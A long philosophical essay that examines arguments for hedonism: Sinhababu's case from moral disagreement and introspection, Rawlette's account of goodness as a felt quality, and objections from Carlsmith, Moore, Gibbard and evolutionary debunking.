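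People could still all be wrong about the questions on which they agree. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues that we should expect this if the same process produces both the agreed beliefs and the disputed ones. For example, Hinduism never explicitly denies the virgin birth of Christ, but a Christian who thinks this doctrine came from the same process as the many Hindu beliefs that Christians reject should give it up, because that process is clearly unreliable. The inference is reasonable if the agreed questions are as hard as the disputed ones, but they may be easier. A student who gets half the difficult sums wrong can still be reliable on simple ones like two plus two.

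A process can also do well in some conditions despite a poor average record. Human vision would have a poor record if people did half their looking in the dark. A defender of ordinary moral judgment could therefore look for conditions in which people's judgments converge, such as when they are calm, well informed, and have nothing to gain. Sinhababu's own method allows this, since researchers could look for convergence without assuming which judgments are true. Convergence wouldn't prove the judgments true, but it would remove the evidence that they are unreliable.

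### Why the usual sources of moral belief do not help

Sinhababu thinks that most moral beliefs come from emotion. Feeling guilty about an act leads people to believe it was wrong, just as the experience of seeing yellow leads them to believe that a wall is yellow. In a later essay, Sinhababu cites experiments in which bad smells in the room or an annoying typeface on a questionnaire led people to judge unsavory acts more harshly. If emotion produces most moral beliefs, it is the large process in the calculation above, and many of the errors must come from it.

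Others, such as Michael Huemer, think we know moral truths through a rational faculty that also gives us knowledge of mathematics. Its success in mathematics would then be a reason to trust it in ethics. Sinhababu replies that a source can be reliable in general but unreliable about one subject. Testimony is usually reliable, but a compulsive gambler's testimony about the next spin of the roulette wheel is not.

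This reply is hard to reconcile with *The Reliable Route*, in which Sinhababu argues that the reliability of a belief-forming process doesn't fundamentally depend on what the beliefs are about. He needs this principle to infer that introspection is reliable about value from its good record with colors and sounds. But a defender of intuition can use the same principle to infer that intuition is reliable about ethics from its good record with arithmetic.

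Sinhababu can answer that we already know intuition has a bad record in ethics. The defender of intuition may then say that the bad record comes from self-interest and custom, which people mistake for intuition. Sinhababu gives a very similar explanation of why some people deny that pleasure is good. But the defender's position is weaker than his, because philosophers try hard to set aside self-interest and custom and still disagree. In the survey, 56 percent thought one ought not to push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track below, and 22 percent thought one ought to.

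The most common method in moral philosophy is *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Sinhababu thinks the skeptical argument defeats this method. People who include the argument's premises among the beliefs they adjust will become skeptics. People who leave the premises out will be testing their principles against judgments they have reason to abandon, and fitting those judgments is no evidence that a principle is true.

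A critic might say that we are more certain that genocide is wrong than that all of Sinhababu's premises are true, so we should give up a premise. Philosophers often reply to skeptics about the external world this way. Sinhababu thinks the reply is weaker against the argument from disagreement, because those skeptics only imagine that we are brains in vats, while people have actually made the moral errors. That difference is real, but it doesn't remove the objection. Even though many people have been wrong about genocide, we can still be more confident that it is wrong than that no one has overlooked a reliable way of forming moral beliefs.

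Conceptual analysis is the one method Sinhababu considers reliable. We can learn by thinking about our concepts that an act can't be both right and wrong, or perhaps that if two acts differ morally only in their consequences, the one with better consequences is right. But these truths only connect moral concepts to each other, and don't imply that anything is good. Testimony has a similar limitation, since trusting other people's moral beliefs is reliable only if those beliefs are mostly true.

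### The case for introspection

Sinhababu needs a process whose reliability we can check without assuming any moral beliefs. According to him, people can tell that an experience of pleasure is good by attending to it, just as they can tell that their experience of looking at a lemon is bright. In his view, things get better when pleasure increases, just as the visual field gets brighter when lemon yellow replaces black. He reports that when he sometimes doubts whether pleasure is really good, he eats or drinks something that tastes pleasant, considers the experience, and is convinced again.

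It matters to the argument that the same process, introspection, produces both our beliefs about how bright or loud an experience is and the belief that pleasure is good. The *truth ratio* of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. If 95 percent of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of them should be about 95 percent confident in it. Introspection has a high truth ratio for beliefs about brightness and loudness, so by induction we should expect a high one for the belief that pleasure is good. This assumes that goodness can be a felt feature of experience, as brightness can. Joe Carlsmith, who criticizes this way of defending hedonism, disputes the comparison.

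Scientists rely on similar inductions. In 1676 Ole Rømer used a telescope to observe an eclipse of one of Jupiter's moons and estimated the speed of light at 214,000 kilometers per second, within 30 percent of the true figure. Nobody could independently check whether telescopes were reliable about Jupiter until centuries later.

The same kind of induction also works against unreliable processes. Sinhababu imagines Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death, hoping that a future society will revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, and nobody should accept his defense that it has never been wrong about freezing his head.

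The induction depends on introspection having a good record, but Eric Schwitzgebel thinks its record is bad. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he calls us "broadly inept" at it and says we answer even basic questions badly, such as how much of the visual field we see clearly, whether thinking feels like anything apart from the images and feelings that accompany it, whether emotional experience is entirely bodily, and whether joy has a distinctive core common to all its instances. The last question is very close to whether all pleasures share a felt goodness, and careful philosophers who introspect on that question have also given opposite answers.

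Sinhababu makes two replies. One is that even Schwitzgebel concedes that people can tell by introspection whether they are in serious pain. Sinhababu infers that they can also tell what the pain is like. This helps less than it seems to, because someone can know that they are in serious pain, and even that it is sharp and throbbing, without knowing that it is bad in the sense that matters to ethics.

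The other reply is that the mistakes usually don't come from introspection. People who are asked how much they see clearly may work out what they must be seeing instead of attending to what they do see, in which case the mistake is in their reasoning. This is plausible, but it creates a problem for the hedonist. If people often confuse what they expect to experience with what they observe, those who report observing the goodness of pleasure may be doing the same, since nearly everyone expects pleasure to be good.

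Other philosophers have defended introspection too. Peels examines experiments on change blindness and inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes or conspicuous objects, and argues that these experiments either don't concern beliefs formed by introspection or don't show that such beliefs are unreliable. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, distinguish, roughly, being aware that one's experience has some feature from being aware of the experience itself, and warn that arguments against introspection may confuse the two. Sinhababu needs the first kind of awareness, because the second is neither true nor false and so has no truth ratio.

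Lee thinks introspection is secure for a reason other than its track record. A hot road can look wet because we perceive the road by having an experience, and the experience may not match the road. When we introspect, we attend to the experience itself, so nothing in between could fail to match it. A demon who made someone hallucinate all their life could deceive them about tomatoes, but not in the same way about how tomatoes looked to them.

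Schwitzgebel disagrees, and holds that such scenarios also threaten our knowledge of our own current experience. Lee's account rules out one kind of mistake, but people can still form a false belief about an experience, as when a nervous patient who expects agony describes a mild ache as terrible. Sinhababu couldn't use Lee's account in place of his own, because we can't infer how often introspective beliefs are true from their immunity to one kind of error.

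### Evolution and the belief that pain is bad

Sharon Street and Richard Joyce support a similar skepticism with evolution rather than disagreement. Shafer-Landau describes the common form of such arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*. Their premises are moral realism and what we know about the evolutionary origins of our moral faculties, and their conclusion is that we have no reason to think those faculties reliable.

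Natural selection favors whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce. True beliefs about where to find food help, so selection tends to make creatures reliable about food. Sinhababu sees no similar reason why true moral beliefs would have helped. People who shared their society's moral mistakes may well have got on better with their neighbors than people who recognized those mistakes.

This argument applies to beliefs on which everyone agrees, where counting conflicting answers can't reveal any error. Perhaps all cultures agree that people should provide for their elderly parents. Sinhababu points out that parents have a lot of influence over their children's moral education, which would explain the agreement whether or not the belief is true.

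Sinhababu thinks that evolution doesn't undermine the belief that pleasure is good. He argues that creatures that didn't know what their experiences were like would have failed to form useful beliefs about their surroundings and died without reproducing, so selection made introspection reliable. The belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of introspection, so it comes from a process that evolved to produce true beliefs, even though selection never favored this belief in particular.

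The weakest part of this reply is the claim that perception depends on introspection. A frog has to see a fly to catch it, but it presumably has no beliefs about what seeing a fly is like. People also usually perceive things without attending to their experience of them. Introspection may have been useful in other ways, such as for noticing blurred eyesight, but it is less obvious that creatures without it would have died.

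Natural selection is a rival explanation of our belief that pain is bad. Creatures that treated pain as something to avoid survived longer than those that did not, and would have done so whether or not pain was bad in itself. If selection favored this attitude directly, the belief that pain is bad is not just a by-product of introspection, and Street and Joyce can treat it like any other moral belief. Sinhababu would have to show that the belief comes from attending to the pain and not from the inherited attitude, which would be difficult because both would lead people to form the same belief on the same occasions.

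Lee has a reply that doesn't depend on how introspection evolved. To debunk a belief, one must be able to conceive of the facts being different while people go on believing the same thing. Lee thinks it is inconceivable that an experience could feel exactly like burning one's hand and not be bad. If that is right, the belief that such pain is bad can't be debunked this way. But people who doubt that pain is bad will also doubt that this is inconceivable, so the reply defends Lee's view without giving them a reason to accept it.

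### Disagreement about pleasure and about hedonism

People disagree about the value of pleasure too, though much less than they do about most moral questions. Lee knows of no one who has defended the possibility of a perfectly rational agent who believes that pain is good and pleasure is bad, though philosophers have defended the possibility of such agents with many other repugnant moral beliefs. If 95 percent of people believe that pain is bad, disagreement guarantees an error rate of only 5 percent. But Sinhababu can't rely on this agreement alone, because he thinks that people's agreement that we should care for our parents may have nothing to do with whether we should.

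Some people think that certain pleasures are bad. Sinhababu attributes this to interference from other processes. When someone feels guilt or disgust about sex, introspection inclines them to believe that sexual pleasure is good, but the guilt or disgust inclines them more strongly to believe that it is bad. Sinhababu concludes that we should disregard the second belief and keep the first, because emotion is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.

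The blog Love of All Wisdom describes a Christian ascetic who attends to a life of increasing piety and decreasing pleasure and finds, as clearly as Sinhababu does in the opposite case, that things are getting better. Sinhababu has a good answer to this particular example. Piety involves a relation to God, and introspection reveals nothing outside experience, so the ascetic's belief can't come from introspection alone.

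The blog's harder, more general question is why the belief that pleasure is good isn't as suspect as other beliefs that come from emotions, since pleasure itself seems to be an emotion or part of one. In the comments, Sinhababu distinguishes goodness that is part of an emotion from goodness that we can detect only by having a further emotion about something. He distrusts only beliefs about the second kind. The distinction is clear, but people can't easily tell which kind their belief is about. Someone contemplating a pleasure may feel glad about it and call it good because of that gladness.

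Hedonism is much more controversial than the claim that pleasure is good. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people whatever experiences they wanted. Of the 1,642 philosophers who answered a question about it in the 2020 survey, 77 percent said they would not enter, 13 percent said they would, and 10 percent gave some other answer. Someone might refuse to enter without rejecting hedonism, because their children need them or because they don't trust the machine. But if pleasure is the only good, it is hard to see what a person without such worries would lose by entering.

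Sinhababu accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive. He says there has been so much moral error that the moral truth would feel wrong to most people, whatever it was. Hedonism will still feel wrong even to hedonists, he adds, just as an optical illusion still looks the same to people who know how it works. This explains why a true theory might seem false, but it applies equally to every other counterintuitive theory, so it is not evidence for hedonism in particular.

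The skeptical argument may also cast doubt on its own premises. Sinhababu says people disagree less about epistemic norms, the standards for forming beliefs, than about morality. Yet 36 percent of the philosophers in the survey favored internalism about justification, roughly the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, and 51 percent favored externalism, which denies this. If that much disagreement discredits a subject, it may discredit the third premise, which is a claim about which beliefs to keep.

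Sinhababu can reply that the third premise needs only induction, which both sides accept, and this seems right. The first premise is harder to defend this way. By the arithmetic above, at least a quarter of the philosophers who answered the question of moral realism are wrong, so moral realists should wonder how reliable philosophical argument is on that question.

### What counts as one process

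How reliable a source is depends on how we describe it. Suppose René sees that Elisabeth has sent him a letter. We can describe the source of his belief as vision, which is reliable, or as "vision of letters or wishful thinking," which is unreliable. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the *generality problem*.

Drawing on work by James Beebe, Samuel Kampa and Jack Lyons, Sinhababu treats a belief-forming process as the broadest unified causal structure that has a predictable truth ratio. Vision is one process because a single function of brightness, distance, size and attention can predict how often visual beliefs are true. Vision and wishful thinking work by different mechanisms, so they don't form one process together. The function doesn't need to include what the beliefs are about. For example, size explains why people can't see most bacteria with the naked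 eye but can see *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, a bacterium that can be as large as three quarters of a millimeter.

The method can cast doubt on moral beliefs without appealing to disagreement. People asked to place one million on a number line between one thousand and one billion often put it about halfway, when it should be very close to one thousand. In another study, one group said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 seabirds from an oil spill, a second group $78 to save 20,000, and a third $88 to save 200,000. If the same poor grasp of large numbers explains both results, the mistake about the number line is a reason not to trust people's judgments about the birds.

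How we divide up processes affects both stages of the argument for hedonism. If emotion is a single process, it produces most moral beliefs, and the arithmetic implies that it is unreliable. But if guilt, disgust, compassion and seven other emotions are separate processes, each producing 9 percent of moral beliefs, the formula sets no lower limit on the error rate of any of them. Compassion could then be reliable even if disgust is not. Sinhababu leaves to future research whether the unreliable process behind disagreements about sex is disgust at sexual practices, disgust in general or emotion as a whole.

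Introspection's good record on judgments like "this sound is loud" supports the belief that pleasure is good only if the same process produces both. Perhaps people introspect that a massage feels pleasant, then conclude that it is good through a different habit of thought. Introspection's record would then support only the belief that the massage is pleasant. Sinhababu grants that such a hidden difference is conceivable, but says that people who bet against induction because its failures are conceivable will lose more often than they win.

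Sinhababu also discusses Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's argument that the process by which we correctly detect other people also leads us to believe in divine agents. By induction from the process's success with people, those beliefs would probably be true, although Sinhababu presumes that they are false. He accepts this result in order to get the cases of Ed and Galileo right.

But the case of pleasure's goodness is more like the case of the gods than like Galileo's. Astronomers eventually confirmed by other means that Jupiter has moons. Nobody has another way to check whether there are gods, or whether pleasure has intrinsic value.

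Experiments might help a little. If a single process produces both kinds of belief, then anything that makes people worse at judging how loud a sound seems, such as distraction or a very complicated experience, should also make their judgments about the goodness of pleasure less consistent. If people said just as confidently when distracted that pleasure is good, that would suggest that they don't learn this by introspection.

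### Whether introspection would reveal other goods

If introspection can reveal that pleasure is good, it might reveal that other experiences are good too. In *Consciousness Is Sublime*, Niikawa (2025) describes introspecting consciousness and feeling awe at its mystery, its complexity, and its connection with well-being. Niikawa argues that awe at something gives some justification for believing that it is sublime, just as fear of a wasp gives some justification for believing that it is dangerous. If nothing outweighs this justification, we have reason to believe that consciousness has aesthetic value in itself.

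Sinhababu could reply that Niikawa learns this by having an emotion *about* consciousness, which is the kind of evidence Sinhababu distrusts. This reply seems adequate, since on Niikawa's own account the awe provides the justification. Sinhababu could add that aesthetic value is not moral value. That reply depends on showing that the value of pleasure is moral value, which he defends with a separate theory of moral concepts.

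The experience of understanding something is a harder case. Someone who finally sees why a proof works may attend to the experience and judge it good, and better than an equally pleasant experience of sitting in the sun. This judgment is about the experience itself and doesn't seem to involve any further emotion. A hedonist can say that understanding the proof is more pleasant, but will have to persuade people who say they have compared the two and disagree. If the hedonist says these people are mistaken about their own experience, introspection looks less reliable, but if they are right, pleasure is not the only good that introspection reveals.

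Love of All Wisdom suggests that reason alone can show that truth is good in itself. Anyone who makes a claim presents it as true and as something others should believe, so anyone who denies that truth is good has already assumed that it is. Sinhababu replies that truth has epistemic value, which matters to theories of justified belief but not directly to morality. A simpler reply is that people who make claims may aim at truth without thinking it good in itself, just as chess players don't have to think checkmate is good in itself to aim at it.

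### Doubt about other values

Sinhababu argues only for doubting other values, not for denying them, because a process's unreliability is a reason to be less confident in the beliefs it produces but doesn't show that they are false.

According to *The Reliable Route*, someone with no other evidence should move their confidence in a belief toward the truth ratio of the process that produced it. In the example above, the process that produces nine tenths of moral beliefs is right about half the time, so a person who relied on it should be about 50 percent confident that friendship is good in itself. That person would still have a strong reason not to give up a friend for a slightly more pleasant life.

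That person would also find it hard to conclude, as Sinhababu's later essay does, that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing. Suppose there are five other candidates, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement, fairness and beauty, and each has an even chance of being good in itself. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of the five is good is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If either all five are good or none is, the probability is 50 percent, which is the highest it can be.

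If the truth ratio were 0.1 and the chances were independent, the probability that none of the five is good would be about 59 percent. That would be enough, but disagreement doesn't easily show that the truth ratio is so low. It can show this about a process that produces belief in many religions, because at most one of them can be true. But friendship and knowledge can both be good, so people who value different things may have noticed different goods.

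## Rawlette's account of goodness as a felt quality

Rawlette thinks that feeling good and being good in itself are the same property, so people who notice that a massage is pleasant need to learn nothing further to know that it is good. Sinhababu, by contrast, has to show that the reliable process by which they notice its pleasantness also lets them learn that it is good. Rawlette first developed her view in the dissertation she wrote as Hewitt and has kept its central claim since.

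### Normative qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the taste of salt, *qualia*. Rawlette thinks felt goodness and felt badness are qualia too. She calls them *normative qualia* because she thinks that, unlike the look of red, they are evaluative in themselves. She needed a new term because "pleasure" and "pain" usually refer to whole experiences, and an ordinary pain includes a bodily sensation as well as the felt badness.

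In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Rawlette says that the goodness of pleasure is something we feel. She rejects the view, held by many hedonists, that goodness is a further property that pleasure has because of how it feels.

She gives a matching account of how we get the idea of goodness, which she thinks comes from feeling pleasure and pain. People blind from birth can learn a lot about light without learning what red looks like. Similarly, on her view, people who had never felt good or bad might still want things and pursue them, but they wouldn't understand what it is for something to be *worth* wanting.

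The philosopher Crispin Wright doubted that experience could give anyone moral concepts in this way. He imagined a small child who gets upset at seeing a jockey whip a horse. The child may only be afraid of the thundering hooves. For the distress to count as moral disapproval, the child must already think of the horse as suffering, and perhaps of the jockey as whipping it for money. So the child needs the concepts before the feeling can be a moral one.

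Hewitt answers that Wright is looking for something too complicated. Fear of the hooves already feels bad, and the child needs no concepts to feel it. As children learn to think abstractly, they can work out from such feelings that some things are bad because of what they lead to, that a thing can be good for one person and bad for another, and eventually that some things are bad all things considered. This is a plausible account of how a child could get the idea of badness, but it isn't evidence that children do get it this way, since a child who got it in some other way would be just as frightened of the horse.

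### Objective but not independent of minds

Hewitt argues that a value can be objective even if it exists only in feelings, because a fact can depend on minds without depending on anyone's judgments. Sinhababu makes the same point about experience in general. Hewitt adds that realists need only independence from judgments. A world without minds would contain no pain, but a burn can still be bad whatever the burned person or anyone else thinks about it.

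Suppose two people see a couple with many children. One thinks large families are good and feels pleased, while the other disapproves and feels displeased. Their feelings depend on their beliefs. But once someone feels displeased, no judgment about the feeling can make it pleasant. Rawlette adds that differences in what people enjoy are no objection to her view. Whether cycling gives a particular person pleasure is a matter of fact, and the person can be wrong about it beforehand.

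This is a good answer to the charge that felt value must be subjective. But independence from judgment isn't enough for moral realism, since the way a lemon tastes to someone doesn't depend on anyone's judgments either. The felt quality makes realism true only if it is really a kind of value.

### Why the feeling is not a sign of some further value

Hewitt thinks the unpleasantness of indignation is itself bad, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. Indignation seems to be about something, such as a cruel act, and some philosophers have hoped that such feelings reveal the wrongness of acts, much as sight reveals the shapes of objects. Hewitt doesn't think normative qualia work this way.

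Her evidence is again that some feelings have no object. She cites the philosopher Murat Aydede's account of patients who felt sudden euphoria, about nothing in particular, five to fifteen seconds after doctors electrically stimulated parts of their brains. Some of these patients were severely depressed.

If pleasure were only a sign of value, it could mislead us, and we would need some other way to check whether the value was there. We don't need a separate check if pleasure is itself the value.

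Rawlette also describes how Paul Brand tried to help patients whom leprosy had left unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. Brand gave them gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned them when they were about to injure themselves, but they ignored the warnings. He then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to feel bad to motivate us.

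The patients' reaction also fits her claim that the badness of pain belongs to the pain itself. They acted to end the pain and did nothing for their fingers, so they didn't treat the pain merely as information about their hands. But Korsgaard, who thinks the painfulness of pain consists in our urge to fight it, would predict the same behavior.

### Four requirements on a realist theory

Hewitt requires a realist theory to explain what we have in mind when we think of something as good, what makes things fit that concept, how we could find out which things fit it, and why we so often get it wrong.

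She illustrates the difficulty with a comparison naturalists like to make. Chemists could discover that water is H₂O because people already knew water as a clear, tasteless liquid. Some naturalists hope to discover in the same way which natural property goodness is. But they haven't told us what goodness looks or feels like, so they have no sample to examine.

Rawlette treats normative qualia as the sample from which we get our idea of goodness. When we think of something as good in itself, she thinks, we have in mind the quality we feel in pleasure. Other pleasures fit this idea because they share that quality, which they would have whatever we called them. Medicine and money can't have it, so they can be good only instrumentally. We know how good our own experiences are by having them, and we infer how good other people's are from their behavior and circumstances, much as we infer that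 other people see colors. She then adds up the good and bad feelings of everyone an action affects, a step that needs its own defense.

The account conflicts with a view, often traced to David Hume, that no description of the world implies anything about value. Hewitt imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colors, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that are hard to describe, and the scientist finds that the only accurate words for them are "good" and "bad." If the scientist is right, a complete description of human experience has to include some evaluations.

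The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the scientist could instead write "pleasant" and "unpleasant." In a later version, Rawlette lets the scientist write either "good" or "positive." But a nihilist can accept an inventory that lists positive and negative feelings. The inventory contains evaluations only if "positive" already means "good" in the sense that matters to ethics, which is what the example was supposed to establish.

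Simon Blackburn has a different reason for denying that we perceive value. If goodness were a quality that people perceived, he argues, a whole culture could perceive it perfectly and not care about it. But caring is essential to morality, so moral thought can't consist in perceiving qualities. Hewitt replies that felt goodness and badness may be exceptions, because it is hard to imagine people who feel awful and have no inclination to stop feeling that way. This seems right, and it answers Blackburn. But Hewitt also believes that the feeling *justifies* wanting it to stop, and her reply doesn't establish that. A smoker's craving motivates just as reliably, and it doesn't follow that the cigarette is worth having.

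### Why people think other things are good in themselves

Rawlette holds that everyone feels intrinsic goodness every day, so she has to explain why most people also attribute it to friendship, justice and knowledge. She explains this by association. When a good feeling regularly accompanies an object or idea, the brain comes to produce that feeling whenever we think of the object or idea. We then take the goodness to belong to the object or idea itself, as people may take the green they experience to be in the grass.

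Association is often useful, since it steers us away from things that have hurt us. But people can develop a lasting disgust for a food because they once happened to fall ill after eating it. We also generalize from the few places and people we know, and we disagree because others generalize from different ones. Rawlette thinks the easiest way to settle such disagreements is for each side to have the other's experiences. As John Stuart Mill observed, things we first want only as means can also come to please us directly. Self-interest confuses us further, because we would like to believe that what is good for us is good overall.

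All of these processes are real, and they probably explain many of our evaluations. But they don't help us tell mistaken evaluations from correct ones. If friendship really were good in itself, people would still feel good when they thought about their friends, and the association would form in the same way. We can conclude that people are mistaken about friendship only if we already know that nothing but feelings can be good in themselves.

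### Moore's open question argument

The best-known objection to defining goodness comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" just meant "pleasant," asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But we can seriously ask whether pleasure is good, so Moore concluded that the two words have different meanings. He thought every other definition of "good" would fail the same test.

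In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard makes the argument clearer with two imaginary philosophers. Hedda believes that only pleasure is good. Désiré believes that "good" simply means "desired," and says that things besides pleasure are good. They plainly disagree, so "good" can't mean "desired." If it did, Désiré would be saying only that people desire things besides pleasure, which Hedda can accept without changing her mind.

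Hewitt accepts the principle behind these arguments, that if two concepts are the same, it is incoherent to say that something falls under one and not the other. So she has to explain why "not all pleasure is good" sounds sensible.

Her main explanation is that "good" has several senses. A child who likes the taste of cough medicine may drink the whole bottle, so the pleasant taste is bad, all things considered, even though it is good in itself. An ascetic who says pleasure is always bad may mean that something more important always outweighs it. When people condemn a torturer's pleasure, they may be condemning the disposition to enjoy other people's agony, which she agrees is among the worst traits a person can have. She insists that the pleasure is still good in itself, and exactly as good as an equally pleasant feeling from nursing an injured bird.

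Her other explanation resembles what Sinhababu says about guilt over sex. Someone who grew up hearing sermons against sensual pleasure may feel shame at the mere word "pleasure," and someone who thinks of a torturer's pleasure will also think of the victim. Both may mistake their feelings about pleasure for a quality of pleasure itself.

To remove these confusions, Rawlette proposes the sentence "Pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way." She thinks that if someone said this in earnest, we would wonder whether they meant the same feelings we do. Gibbard would say that such a person has crazy values but isn't confused about any concept, as he says of the man in Philippa Foot's example who thinks that clasping one's hands is good, for no further reason. Hewitt replies that when someone calls pain good in every way, we also can't tell what they mean by "good," unless they are merely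 expressing approval.

Hewitt's two explanations work well for the ascetic and the torturer, but not for the nihilist, who thinks that pleasure is neither good nor bad. The nihilist isn't thinking of pleasure's long-term effects and needn't have heard any sermons. If the definition is correct, nihilists contradict themselves whenever they say they enjoyed something. The sentence about pleasure being bad in every way doesn't help, because nihilists reject it too. Even if it is absurd to call pleasure bad, it doesn't follow that pleasure is good, just as the absurdity of calling the number seven wet doesn't make it dry.

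Moore's argument isn't conclusive either. A correct definition can be hard to recognize, so a question can seem open even when the meanings of the words determine the answer, and Moore later admitted that his proofs were fallacious. Hewitt agrees with him that nobody can define goodness in terms that are not evaluative, but she thinks the felt quality is already evaluative, so she can use it to define goodness. Moore's argument therefore doesn't refute her definition, but she still has to give a reason to accept it.

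### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith argues that acquaintance with pleasure isn't such a reason. His argument about naturalists applies to Rawlette. He counts her as a naturalist because she identifies goodness with a feeling, and he thinks we can describe that feeling without evaluating it. He has a separate argument against people who think goodness lies outside the natural world.

In his example, Phoebe is a physicist who is close to finishing a theory that may win her a Nobel Prize, and she spends her evenings with a family she loves. She strongly prefers this life to a somewhat more pleasant one in an experience machine. After ten psychologists declared her of sound mind, she signed a public statement saying so, and she has hung a notarized copy on her front door.

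Phoebe's neighbor Allan has become convinced that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. One night he drugs her, puts her in an experience machine and leaves in her place an android that her family will never be able to tell from her. Phoebe now floats in a glass vat, with more pleasure and less pain than before. Wendell, who lives across the street and can see through walls, thinks Allan has done something terribly wrong. He objects because it was Phoebe's life and she had said no, not because of how much pleasure there is in the world.

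Rawlette could condemn Allan too. She thinks that a society in which utilitarians kept interfering in other people's lives would be chaotic, and that a person in an experience machine can do nothing if the machine breaks down. Carlsmith expects hedonists to make such arguments and sets them aside, because Wendell's conviction isn't about the consequences.

Wendell also believes that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to keep this belief and give up the one about Phoebe, since, the hedonist says, he is directly acquainted with the pleasure but not with the violation of her autonomy. But Wendell is acquainted only with how pleasant the bath is. To get from its pleasantness to its goodness, he needs the premise that goodness is pleasantness by definition. If he accepts this premise, he can say he is acquainted with the bath's goodness, but this only restates that he is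 acquainted with its pleasantness. If he doesn't accept it, paying more attention to the bath won't persuade him, because a theory about the meaning of "good" isn't something he can feel.

Carlsmith expects the same problem to arise for other naturalists. If "good" refers to whatever property causes people to use the word, we would have to study how people use it to find out what that property is, and our acquaintance with pleasure would give us no reason to expect in advance that the property is pleasure. He also suspects that the dispute between hedonists of this kind and nihilists is merely verbal, since both sides agree that pleasant experiences exist. In a footnote, he allows that his objection may not count against Rawlette, who may not be trying to base hedonism on our special access to pleasure.

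### A reply on Rawlette's behalf

Rawlette can agree that acquaintance doesn't prove the definition but still count it as part of the evidence. She might ask Wendell what he means when he says that Allan's act was wrong apart from its consequences, and he may say that it ought not to have happened. She can then ask where he got the idea of something that ought not to be. Her own answer is that he has felt it every time he was in pain. If Wendell can't suggest another source, he has some reason to think that his idea of badness came from feelings and that he has mistakenly extended it to something that isn't a feeling.

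On this reply, acquaintance supports the definition because it helps to explain how we could have an idea of value. We can then judge the definition, like other theories, by whether it explains more than its rivals. This answers part of Carlsmith's objection. Wendell no longer has to discover the meaning of "good" by attending to his bath, and his belief about the bath now has one advantage over his belief about Phoebe, because Rawlette can explain where the content of the bath belief came from.

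The reply doesn't fully succeed, because the origin of an idea doesn't determine what the idea applies to. Children may get the idea of a cause from pushing their toys, but they are right to apply it later to the moon and the tides, which nobody pushes. In the same way, Wendell may have learned from pain that some things ought not to be, and then recognized that Phoebe's imprisonment is one of them. To show that he is mistaken, Rawlette has to show that the feeling is part of what he means by "ought not to be", not just how he learned the idea.

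Wendell's own behavior suggests that it isn't. If he believed that there was a bad feeling in the vat, reminding him that Phoebe feels wonderful would change his mind, and it doesn't. Rawlette would say that he is projecting his own horror onto what Allan did. But when people learn that the green they experience may not be in the grass, they can easily stop believing that it is. Many philosophers know the argument that their horror at such cases is only a feeling of their own, and they still believe that Allan wronged Phoebe. Carlsmith also finds it a strange mistake to think that unconscious objects contain the special way pleasure feels.

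Rawlette's own doubts are further evidence against defining "good in itself" as "feeling good". Asked about the most likely problem with her view, she told 80,000 Hours that she feels drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has a value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She suspects that this intuition is mistaken, but allows that it might make sense to people who were much smarter. Many readers will share this reasonable doubt. But if being good in itself means feeling good, she is wondering whether caring could feel good in a way that nobody feels. She treats the idea that caring has this further value as a possibility she can't rule out, rather than as a confusion.

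So Carlsmith is right that this case for hedonism depends on a disputed theory of what "good" means, and we are much less sure of that theory than of how a hot bath feels. By Sinhababu's standards, the disagreement among Moore, Gibbard and Rawlette about the meaning of "good" is a reason for caution.

Rawlette could instead claim only that feeling bad is *one* way of being bad. This wouldn't support hedonism, because Wendell could accept it and still believe that Allan wronged Phoebe. It would still explain how the person with the burned hand knows that something bad is happening. But without the definition, Rawlette would need some other reason to think that an experience that feels bad is bad.

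## Whether "it feels bad" implies "it is bad"

If badness isn't by definition a way of feeling, saying that a burn feels bad is different from saying that it is bad. Many philosophers think the second claim can't be derived from the first, because they accept Hume's principle, which Lee words as "No ethical conclusion is derivable from purely descriptive premises." Suppose someone sees a child with a burned hand and infers that something bad is happening. According to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom Lee quotes, that person has presupposed that pain is bad, and no plain matter of fact entails this.

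People who accept the principle can still think that value depends on descriptive facts. Most philosophers agree that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ descriptively. They call this the *supervenience* of value on descriptive facts. Those who accept the principle only deny that someone who knew all the descriptive facts could work out the value facts from them. Logicians have found odd exceptions to the principle. For example, "it is raining" entails "either it is raining or stealing is wrong". But few philosophers think such examples threaten the main idea.

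Rawlette got around the principle by saying that a complete description of pain already includes its badness. Someone who rejects her definition might say that we are directly aware of a badness over and above the feeling, though Carlsmith thinks this view is hopeless. Or they might say, as Lee does, that the principle is false about experiences.

### A badness beyond the feeling

Carlsmith counts anything purely descriptive as natural, so in his usage conscious experiences are natural even if they aren't physical. Non-naturalists think value is something beyond the natural, and he thinks the most serious objection to their view concerns knowledge. On the usual version of the view, non-natural properties don't cause anything. So if eating bricks were good and pleasure were not, nobody would notice. People would still enjoy hot baths, avoid bricks and call the baths good, as they would if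 nothing were good at all. If our beliefs about goodness would be the same whatever was good, it is hard to see what could justify them.

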